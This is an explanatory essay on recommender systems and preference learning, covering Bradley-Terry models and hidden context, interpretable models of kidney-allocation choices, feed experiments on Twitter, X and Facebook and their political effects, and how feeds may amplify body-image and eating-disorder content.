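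But reaching those films took more effort from the user. Dean and colleagues show that a user can reach every available item if she can change as many ratings as the vector has numbers, provided the rated items are different enough. Changing 16 ratings takes a short evening, but changing 512 takes much longer. When users could rate only five new films, the models with shorter vectors let them reach more of the catalogue. A designer who makes a model more expressive without adding controls may therefore leave users with less influence over what they see.

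### One score for everyone

A preference model can also learn from comparisons, in which people choose between two options. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a score u and assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. If the scores are equal, it predicts that people will choose each item half the time. If one item's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance that people choose it is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 2.2, the chance is 90 per cent. Training finds the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Chatbot developers use the same method to learn from people's comparisons of two responses.

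The model assumes that a preference between A and B does not depend on what else is available. It therefore cannot represent a user who wants one post about a war and then no more. The Stanford chapter says that the model also treats choices as irrational if they vary with circumstances. The chapter's example is an overworked academic reviewer, whose choices may reflect fatigue more than taste.

Trouble also arises from **hidden context**, meaning facts that affect a preference but are missing from the model's data. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a video with flashing lights gives 90 per cent of people a benefit of 1 and gives the other 10 per cent a migraine, which costs them 20. The alternative is a blank screen worth 0. If everyone chooses what is better for them, 90 per cent choose the video. The fitted score and the average benefit then point in opposite directions:

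fitted score = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = +2.2

mean utility = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

If the migraine had a value of −5, the mean would be +0.4, and if it had a value of −2,000, the mean would be −199.1. In both cases 90 per cent of people would choose the video, so the fitted score would be +2.2. The score is the same because a comparison records which option someone chose but not how much it mattered to them.

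A score of +2.2 misranks the video for people with migraines, and −1.1 would misrank it for the other 90 per cent. An accurate model needs a separate score for each group and some way to tell the groups apart. Personalised recommenders can often use viewing history to do this, since people who get migraines from flashing videos probably learn to skip them. It is harder to infer a condition from viewing history if it draws people towards the content that hurts them, as an eating disorder may.

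Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks items by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An item's Borda count here is the average probability that people choose it over the other items. The proof already assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give any item any score, so collecting more comparisons or training a larger network would not stop the model from ranking items this way.

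A small simulation illustrates how the Borda count differs from mean utility. Items lie on a scale from 0 to 1. An item below 0.8 is worth its position on the scale, while an item at 0.8 or above is worth either twice its position or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. An item at 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than any item below 0.8, but its Borda count is 0.5, the same as for an item worth only 0.4. Ordinary preference learning on this problem produced scores that closely followed the Borda count.

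If hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every item, the learned order matches the order of mean utilities. The two orders can differ when some items matter much more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students. For poorer students, the information may decide whether they can afford to go. A chatbot trained on all users' comparisons would learn to leave it out.

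The problem goes beyond a majority outvoting a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry order can be wrong even when most people prefer the item with the higher mean utility in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of mean utilities from comparisons, for much the same reason that the flashing video's score stayed at +2.2 however bad the migraine was.

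Mean utility is not obviously the right target either. As Siththaranjan and colleagues note, the Borda count gives less weight to extreme preferences, which can be an advantage if a few people with very strong and dangerous tastes would otherwise outweigh everyone else. But a known weakness of the Borda count is that people can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

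One proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of possible scores for each item instead of a single one. One version describes the range by a mean and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide range is a sign that people disagree about the item or judge it differently in different circumstances. The system can then mark such items down as a precaution.

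The team tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot responses. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The model's input did not include which criterion people had used, so this was hidden context. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the team used only the helpfulness data, and 77 per cent with only the harmlessness data. With both mixed, the figure fell to 53 per cent, so the method detected that information was missing.

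The team then used prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1 per cent of these prompts. The distributional models did worse, at 30.5 and 32.1 per cent, until the team added the penalty for uncertain scores, which lowered their rates to 20.3 and 13.4 per cent. They picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

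The method would help less with the flashing video if that one comparison were all the data. The mean-and-variance version assumes a bell curve, which always has a positive mean when 90 per cent of its area is above zero. A cautious recommender might still withhold the video, but it would withhold it from everyone, because the method detects disagreement without identifying who gets migraines.

### Fixed weights and rules of thumb

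Even a model of a single person can fail if it assumes the wrong kind of reasoning. A linear model multiplies each feature of an option by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If it scores patients by their number of dependents, five dependents must count five times as much as one. No weight can reproduce the rule of someone who only considers whether a patient has any dependents. Statisticians call this misspecification, which here means that the model's assumptions rule out the true relation between preferences and behaviour.

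Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tried to build a model that can represent such rules. They tested it on choices about which of two patients should get a donated kidney. These choices are moral judgements about strangers rather than wishes about one's own treatment, but the modelling problem is the same. In earlier interviews by Keswani and colleagues, people described using thresholds ("any dependents or none") and tallies of how many features favour each patient.

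The model works in two steps. It first edits each feature separately, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or giving less credit for each additional unit. It then combines the edited features to decide between the patients, for instance with the Bradley-Terry formula. Cousins and colleagues derive this structure from five axioms:

1. The order in which someone sees the two options makes no difference.
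2. How strongly someone prefers A to B, and B to C, settles how strongly they prefer A to C.
3. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that would produce that probability of choice. This is a technical condition.
4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
5. As a looser alternative to the fourth axiom, certain features may alter how the others count.

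The first three axioms imply that a person's choices depend on the difference between two scores. Adding the fourth axiom makes each score a sum of separately edited features. Replacing the fourth with the fifth allows the editing to depend on context, so years of life gained might matter only for patients without dependents. A linear model is the special case in which editing only multiplies each feature by a weight.

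The data came from two existing studies, with 15 and 40 participants. Patients in the first study differed in their number of dependents, expected years of life gained, alcohol consumption and criminal record. Those in the second differed in elderly dependents, years gained, time on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Cousins and colleagues also simulated five decision-makers who followed rules of thumb from the interviews. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70 per cent of that person's choices, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

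| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model (cross-entropy version) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression (fixed weights) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
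| Single decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-step model was hardly more accurate than fixed weights for the real participants. Its lead was larger for the simulated decision-makers, but the team built those to use the kinds of rules that the model can represent. Accuracy alone gives little reason to abandon linear models for this task.

The two-step model's main advantage is that people can read it. For one participant in the first study, its curves suggest that having any dependents mattered much more than how many, that past crimes hardly counted, and that years gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. A linear model fitted to the same person was almost as accurate (76 per cent against 78) but could not show the threshold or the interaction. The participant may not have thought this way, since several rules can produce similar choices. In the simulations, where the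 true rules were known, the model recovered them. One simulated decision-maker gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and the fitted curve rose at about that value.

A neural network can also fit a threshold rule, and the one in this study came within two percentage points of the two-step model on the simulated data. But the network spreads the rule across many internal weights, which makes it hard to check which preference it has learned. A doctor who wanted to know whether it treated one dependent the same as five would have to feed it test cases and compare the results.

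Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether users understand or trust these models. Their axioms also describe an idealised decision-maker, whereas real people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that obeys the axioms cannot reproduce such a cycle. This could be a fault or a useful correction, depending on whether the person would stand by those preferences on reflection.

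They also suggest that online recommenders may not need this kind of fidelity, because accurate predictions of behaviour may be enough. This is reasonable only while new choices resemble the recorded ones. For example, if every patient in the training data has either one dependent or none, a linear model and a threshold rule could fit the data equally well, and no accuracy test on similar patients would tell them apart. Their predictions would differ for a patient with five dependents.

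## Distorted perceptions of politics

People who say that recommender systems distort politics may mean any of four things. Suppose a woman in Ohio votes Democrat and follows friends, a local newspaper and a few political accounts on X.

1. Her feed may select political posts unevenly, for instance by showing her the angriest tenth of what those accounts publish.
2. Her feelings about Republicans, her political out-group, may grow colder. Researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap between the two ratings is affective polarization.
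3. She may form false beliefs about what other people think, such as that most Republicans approve of political violence.
4. Her own opinions may change, for example on immigration or the war in Ukraine.

Any of these can happen without the others. A user could see angrier posts every day without being affected by them, or change her mind about immigration while liking Republicans as much as before. Some are also more harmful than others. An uneven selection of posts does no harm unless it affects a reader, and a changed opinion may be an improvement.

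### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured the first two outcomes on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and hid those tweets during collection. At the same time, the team collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of ranking from the effect of the user's own choices, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets even without ranking.

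Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They reported the emotions they saw in each tweet, the emotions they felt, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether reading it made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table shows the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

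| Outcome | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Anger in the tweet (all tweets) | +0.47 |
| Anger in the tweet (political tweets) | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt (political tweets) | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
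| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking showed people angrier tweets, especially about politics, and made them feel slightly worse about the other political side. Participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that looked only at time spent would not have seen that its users preferred the chronological feed for political tweets.

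The audit's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and answering questions on about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. They might also have misjudged an author's anger or hostility, but OpenAI's language model GPT-4 gave similar results when the team asked it the same questions.

The chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline either. Users often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and people who tweet may learn to write the kind of tweets that ranking promotes. Both would make the chronological feed more like the ranked one, so the audit may underestimate the long-term effects of ranking. It may also overstate the effect on readers' feelings, because it recorded their reactions to single tweets, and someone can feel worse about Republicans after reading a tweet and forget it within hours.

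### A feed built from what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a different feed. They gave a tweet 1 point if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. They kept each person's ten highest-scoring tweets and broke ties at random. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, and its tweets made readers happier.

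However, the simulated feed was less hostile than Twitter's ranking almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both. The simulated feed was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

A Democrat who picked tweets this way would mostly remove Republicans insulting Democrats and keep Democrats insulting Republicans. On Facebook, Agan and colleagues had found the opposite for race and religion, where users' stated preferences were more even-handed than their feeds. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be partly deliberate. That is plausible, since many people are proud of their party loyalty and few would defend a racial bias. But judging twenty tweets one by one in a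 survey doesn't take much reflection, so the answers can't show what these users would want after thinking about a month of such feeds.

The simulation also drew from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. Readers might have welcomed civil tweets from the other party if the pool had contained more of them.

It is unclear whether seeing less of the other party is bad for people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* that some field experiments that increased exposure to the other party found less polarization, while others found more. The effect probably depends on what the other party is saying.

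### Experiments that changed people's feeds

To learn whether a feed's effects last after people stop reading, researchers have to assign feeds at random and measure the results later. Guess and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election, giving some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one. They measured affective polarization between two weeks and three months after the start, as Milli and colleagues recount, and found no significant effect.

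*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion experiment that reduced how much participants saw from sources that shared their politics. The change did not measurably reduce polarization. Participants spent about as much time on Facebook as before. They saw fewer like-minded posts but engaged with a larger share of those they saw, which suggests that they wanted at least some of the posts the experiment removed.

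Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change. In the summer of 2024 they recruited X users whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political, and 1,256 completed the study. A browser extension reordered each participant's "For You" feed as it loaded. A language model first checked every political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to working across party lines. The team acted on posts that expressed at least four of the eight, which I will call hostile posts.

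One experiment, with 727 participants, moved hostile posts far down the feed. The other, with 529, added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had a control group, and the changes lasted a week. Northeastern University, describing the version that *Science* published in 2025, reported an effect of about two degrees on the thermometer in each direction.

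Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested X's own ranking instead of a modified one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had already been using the ranked feed, so the team could measure the effects of switching ranking off as well as on.

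| Change to the feed | Platform and year | Time until measurement | Feelings about the parties | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking off (Guess and colleagues) | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | 2 weeks to 3 months | No significant effect | No detectable effect |
| 91% less exposure to hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | X, 2024 | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party | – |
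| 23% more exposure to hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | X, 2024 | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party | – |
| Ranking on (Gauthier and colleagues) | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant effect | 0.12 SD more conservative |
| Ranking off (Gauthier and colleagues) | X, 2023 | 7 weeks | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The shift in opinions came from people who had been using the chronological feed. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, though the sample was too small to be sure.

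Research on YouTube has found little evidence of strong effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports three experiments, one on gun policy and two on the minimum wage, that compared slanted recommendations with more balanced ones. Earlier research had also cast doubt on the idea that YouTube's recommender leads people step by step to extremist videos. According to Milli and colleagues, later studies found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

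### Why the results differ

Duration alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the longer experiments found less effect on feelings than the one-week experiment did. Some effects fade quickly. In the study by Piccardi and colleagues, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but the difference had gone by the final survey. Their warmer feelings towards the other party were still measurable the day after the experiment ended, but nobody checked how long they lasted after that.

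A better explanation is that the experiments changed different things. Turning on X's ranking changes much of the feed at once. Gauthier and colleagues found that political posts rose only from 46.5 to 50.2 per cent of the feed, while the share from entertainment accounts rose considerably and the share from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent. Any effect of extra hostility could have been too small to notice among these changes, or something else could have offset it. The reranking experiment removed nearly all hostile posts and left the rest of the feed in its original order.

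Even so, the effects on feelings were small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the reduction and from −4.79 to −0.17 for the increase, so the true effects could be close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues equate their results to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. This comparison makes two degrees sound large because the long-term rise has been slow, at less than one degree a year.

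The accounts people follow help explain why switching ranking off had no effect on opinions. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. The share of posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was then 9 percentage points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns ranking off after years of using it still follows the accounts it introduced, and so still sees much of the same content. The same may have been true of the Facebook and Instagram users in 2020.

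The results may also reflect differences between people who choose a chronological feed and those who don't. The people who chose it were older and better educated on average, and followed the news more. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the team didn't measure, such as how much control they like to have.

Platform and timing also matter. The reranking experiment took place on X, which attracts people interested in politics, in the months before a presidential election. On average, about a third of participants' feeds was political. People who see less political content, such as someone who sees two political posts a day on Instagram, have less to react to.

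All these experiments changed some users' feeds and left the rest of the platform as it was. If ranking leads politicians and activists to write angrier posts, people in both the treatment and control groups see them, so comparing the groups doesn't measure this effect. People who take a complete break from a platform avoid those posts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. But they also gave up everything else on Facebook, so the experiment can't show how much of the change was due to ranking or to what ranking leads people to write.

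### False beliefs about what others think

A feed can mislead people about public opinion even when every post in it is sincere. Suppose that 20 of a town's 100 residents feel strongly about a planned bypass, ten on each side. Half of them post about it, but only five of the other 80 residents do. Two-thirds of those posting then have strong views, compared with a fifth of the town. Someone who read every post in chronological order, without a recommender, would think the town was bitterly divided.

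*Rational Silence and False Polarization* (Sarkar and Hadfield, 2024) presents a game-theoretic model of how public opinion can look more polarized without anyone changing their mind. Each user has a fixed opinion and decides whether to express it and how intensely. Speaking is more rewarding when a user's own side posts intensely and less rewarding when the other side does. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by acting differently, people with extreme opinions tend to use intense language and moderates tend to stay silent.

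The model then adds media and advocacy organisations. Some want as many people as possible to speak. Others want to pull public opinion towards their own position, and do so by making the other side seem more extreme than it is. A recommender that maximises engagement matches users with one kind of organisation or the other, which sorts the population into communities that each see a skewed sample of opinion. The silent users end up holding moderate opinions while believing that everyone else's are extreme.

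These results are theoretical and depend on the model's assumptions about users' motives. But they show that people can form false beliefs about others even when the recommender misjudges no one. In the bypass example, the moderates' opinions are missing because the moderates never posted them, so even a perfect estimate of each reader's preferences would not supply those opinions.

Evidence about actual beliefs is mixed. Brady and colleagues (2023), cited by Piccardi and colleagues, found that people overestimate moral outrage in online social networks and that this inflates their beliefs about hostility between groups. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* similarly suggests that digital media may increase perceived polarization more than actual polarization.

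*Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* summarises a study by Lees and colleagues that followed Americans through the 2020 election and asked how much they thought the other party hated them. How active people were on social media did not predict their answers. People who began posting more about politics came to perceive the other party more accurately. They may have learned from arguing online, or been paying more attention to the election in general. Neither explanation fits the simple view that more time in political feeds makes people more wrong about their opponents.

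None of this research tests whether people form different beliefs about others when their feed is based on a wrong estimate of their preferences rather than an accurate one. A recommender might also struggle to serve a reader who wants an accurate picture of what others think, because a model that scores each post separately can't represent a preference for a fair sample of opinion across the whole feed.

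### Recommenders that guess a reader's politics

A recommender that uses a language model could introduce a different error by guessing someone's politics from their age, gender or location and choosing posts to match. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem, in which a system infers some of a user's attributes from others it observes and may then rely too heavily on a wrong inference. It cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which a conversational recommender tended to suggest cheaper restaurants in response to names associated with Black people.

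Suppose that 65 of every 100 women under 30 in a city lean left. A recommender that treats all of them as left-leaning will misjudge the other 35. If it shows those 35 mostly left-wing posts, they will probably click on few of them, and the system may infer that they aren't interested in politics. Because it rarely showed them anything else, it will have little evidence that it misjudged their political leanings.

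This risk is greatest for new users, because the system has little other information about them. It has better evidence about people who have written a lot online. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two language models could reliably identify forum users' political alignment, even from posts that weren't about politics. Combining predictions from many posts by the same person substantially improved accuracy. With that much text, age and gender would presumably add little.

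Chatbots can make similar inferences during a conversation. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) explains that ChatGPT forms an implicit picture of its user from details such as location and hobbies. The study examines how ChatGPT's answers vary with the political views it infers for invented users who never state their politics. A recommender ranks a feed instead of answering questions, so it might use the same information differently or not at all.

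A recommender system may guess a user's politics correctly and still misjudge what they want to see. A left-leaning woman may want no politics in her feed, or may want to know what conservatives are saying. A system that assumed she wanted left-leaning content would be wrong in both cases.

Language models can also skew a political feed without guessing anything about the reader. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models pick 10 posts at a time from sets of 100. The posts came from 1,000 people who had reported their own politics in a survey. When the models were given only the text, centrists' share of the chosen posts was 4.9 percentage points lower than their share of the rest, while the share was 3.8 points higher for left-leaning authors and 2.6 points higher for right-leaning ones. The models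 favoured opinionated posts about news and social issues, which accounts for part of this pattern. Adding the authors' politics, age and gender made little further difference.

If moderates already post less, a ranking like this would make them even harder to find. The skew was strongest when the models were told to choose controversial posts and weakest when they were told to choose popular ones, so a designer has some control over it. The models were choosing posts for a general purpose, not for a particular reader, so the skew is not an error about anyone's preferences. One of the three models was GPT-4o Mini, which is now old, and newer models may choose differently.

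### Applying the four-step test

The evidence is most complete for feelings about the out-group. The first step is to establish whether the model was wrong about what people wanted, and the Twitter audit suggests that it was for political tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion using a different method in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American X users about their values, such as tradition, security and caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed by posts in their feeds. They then calculated how closely the order of importance of the values in each feed matched the user's own, on a scale from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

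Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well (0.30), but the values that X's ranking favoured were slightly opposed to users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the favoured values matched Republicans' very slightly. This is weaker evidence than people's own answers about which posts they want, because someone who cares most about kindness may still want to read about crime.

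Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and those that Democrats replied to ran slightly against their values. People often reply to argue, and X's published weights had counted a predicted reply as much as 27 predicted likes. If the system treats an argument as a sign of interest, it will show people more posts to argue with. This would be an error of the first kind described earlier, learning from the wrong signal, and it would meet the second step because it changes the feed.

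The explanation is still tentative. The team recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, but only about 65 (6.8 per cent) were replies. It also did not test whether replies caused the mismatch. X has since reduced the weight it gives to replies, so a new audit could check whether the mismatch has shrunk.

The hostile posts may have other causes. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) found that posts about the opposing party attracted more engagement, though its data could not establish why. Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, but that political posts as a whole drew more than other posts. A ranking might therefore promote hostile posts because it promotes political posts in general. A platform's owner may also want certain political content to spread,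 in which case correcting the preference model would not remove that content.

The reranking experiment supports the third step, that what people see affects how they feel about the other party. The effect is small, and it is unclear how long it lasts.

The fourth step, that an accurate model would show users something less harmful, is the weakest. The feed that followed users' stated preferences kept the attacks on their political opponents and did not significantly change how users felt about those opponents. Some users may, on reflection, want to see those attacks. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by Zimmerman and colleagues, who found that Twitter users were drawn to relatively extreme members of their own side when choosing whom to retweet. A more accurate model might not reduce the harm for such users.

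Milli and colleagues found a version of their feed that greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own political side. When a participant had given several tweets the same score, this version chose the less hostile ones instead of choosing at random. It never ranked a tweet below one that the participant wanted less, so it followed the ratings as closely as the original did. But the improvement came from a separate rule against hostility, not a better estimate of what people wanted.

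The experiment on X's ranking shows that the feed can change people's political opinions, but it didn't measure whether people wanted the posts that changed them. Many people chose to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was turned off, which suggests that they did want those posts. Whether the change was harmful depends on whether the posts misled people, which the experiment didn't test either.

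## Lowered self-esteem and body image

A person may keep watching videos about dieting and appearance that make her feel worse about her body, and get more of them because she watched, even though she wishes they would stop appearing. Hostile political posts can be different, because some people want them and would still want them after thinking it over.

### What researchers measure

Self-esteem is a person's overall judgement of their own worth. It is usually measured with the Rosenberg scale, on which people rate how far they agree with ten statements about themselves. Body dissatisfaction is narrower and means unhappiness with one's shape, weight or looks. A student can think well of herself in general and still hate how her legs look.

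Researchers usually measure body dissatisfaction by questionnaire. In *Risk of Instagram dieting trends on eating behaviour and body satisfaction*, Davey, Newman and colleagues randomly assigned 403 women to three groups to study the risk of viewing posts about "clean eating" and what people eat in a day. The women completed the Body Image States Scale, which asks how people feel about their bodies at that moment, and answered questions about eating adapted from an eating disorder questionnaire. Because people's feelings about their bodies change within hours, some researchers ask about them repeatedly. In the University of Melbourne's *Social Networks and Eating Behaviours*, 151 people answered questions on their phones six times a day for a week about body dissatisfaction, urges to restrict food, and diet content they had seen.

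Social comparison is the habit of judging oneself against other people. The psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the idea in 1954. Comparing oneself with someone who seems better off can be encouraging, but also dispiriting, especially if the other person's photographs are posed and edited. Researchers measure social comparison by asking people how often they compare themselves with others.

Most of the evidence for the claim, often made, that social media lowers self-esteem concerns body dissatisfaction, symptoms of eating disorders, or general mood. These tend to go together with low self-esteem, but a change in one doesn't prove a change in the others.

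### How lingering could change a feed

The proposed mechanism has five steps:

1. A girl who already worries about her body sees a video of someone thinner and compares herself with them.
2. The comparison makes her feel worse, but it also holds her attention.
3. The recommender records a long viewing time and predicts that she will watch similar videos.
4. It ranks those videos higher, and they displace others.
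5. The extra comparisons deepen the worry, so the next such video is even harder to skip.

The third step is where the preference model goes wrong, by treating attention as liking.

Small differences in attention can compound. Suppose that 3 per cent of the girl's feed is about bodies and dieting, that she spends three times as long on each of these posts as on others, and that the system gives each kind of post the same share of her next feed as it had of her viewing time. The share about bodies and dieting rises to 8 per cent after one round, 22 per cent after two and 46 per cent after three. These numbers are made up. Real recommenders also use other signals and have rules that limit repetition, and the girl may get bored of these posts.

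*Association between engagement with appearance and eating related TikTok content* (Dondzilo, Rodgers and Dietel, 2024) links engagement with such content to eating disorder symptoms through recommended content and appearance comparisons. This is consistent with engagement leading to more such recommendations, then to comparisons and then to symptoms, but an association can't establish which step came first.

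### What vulnerable users see

Reuters obtained an internal Meta study of Instagram and described it in *Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (2025). During the 2023–24 school year, Meta asked 1,149 teenagers whether and how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually reviewed a sample of what those teenagers saw over three months.

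The researchers looked for "eating disorder adjacent" content, which includes prominent display of the chest, buttocks or thighs, explicit judgements about body types, and material related to disordered eating or negative body image. Instagram does not ban these posts. They made up 10.5 per cent of the content seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies, and 3.3 per cent of the content seen by the others. Provocative content in general, including posts that Meta classifies as "risky behavior" and "suffering", made up 27 per cent of what the first group saw and 13.6 per cent of what the others saw.

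Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish whether this material made teenagers feel bad or teenagers who felt bad looked for it. Sorting teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram made this harder to establish, since some may have been in the first group because of what they had seen there.

It would also be hard to identify vulnerable teenagers from their feeds. If everyone in the study viewed the same number of posts, the 926 others saw about 57 per cent of the eating disorder adjacent posts. Most people who see such a post may therefore be unharmed by it.

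In *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024) compared the TikTok feeds of 42 people with eating disorders, about three-quarters of whom had anorexia nervosa, and 49 healthy people. They analysed 1.03 million videos delivered in one month. The feeds of those with eating disorders contained 146 per cent more videos about appearance, 142 per cent more about exercise and 335 per cent more about dieting, according to the online article *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*. They also contained more videos that the team classed as toxic eating disorder content.

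Both studies show that vulnerable users see more of this material, but neither separates the recommender's effect from the effects of which accounts people follow, what they search for and which videos they finish. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed Meta's study for Reuters, said that it supports the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them harmful content. She pointed out that much of what people see comes from the feed and not from search. But a feed could produce the same result by responding to what people do, without profiling their psychology.

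A measure from Kovacs and colleagues could help separate the two. They label films and stories with content warnings and define

warning amplification = (share of top recommendations with the warning ÷ share of the user's history with the warning) − 1

Suppose 10.5 per cent of a teenager's recommendations are about dieting. If dieting videos made up 10 per cent of her history, the recommender amplified them by only 5 per cent, roughly matching her past behaviour. If they made up 3.5 per cent, the amplification is 200 per cent. Even if amplification is low, the recommender may be part of the cause, because earlier recommendations shaped her history too.

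Test accounts avoid the problem of an existing history but have other limitations. For *TikTok propelled our account into a pro-eating disorder void*, published by the campaign group Media Matters, Little (2025) and her team opened a new account and ran searches. They reported that TikTok then recommended content promoting eating disorders, although it had banned the hashtag #SkinnyTok. Because the team used only one account, with no real person behind it, the test shows that the recommender can lead a user to such content but not how often it does.

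### Why systems confuse recovery with promotion

The clearest cases of misjudged preference involve people who are trying to recover. A woman recovering from anorexia might watch videos of people eating a full breakfast and talking about regaining weight. Videos that promote anorexia may also show meals and bodies and mention weight. They share a topic and much of their vocabulary with the recovery videos, but they encourage her to restrict what she eats.

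A recommender can confuse videos that support recovery from an eating disorder with videos that promote eating disorders. If it builds an item's vector from words and images, it may place the two kinds close together because they look and sound alike. If it learns from viewing histories, it may connect them without analysing their content, because many people in recovery used to watch the harmful kind and some still do. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) warns that this association can distress people in recovery and even lead to relapse, citing *Recommender System-Induced Eating Disorder Relapse* (Golbeck, 2025).

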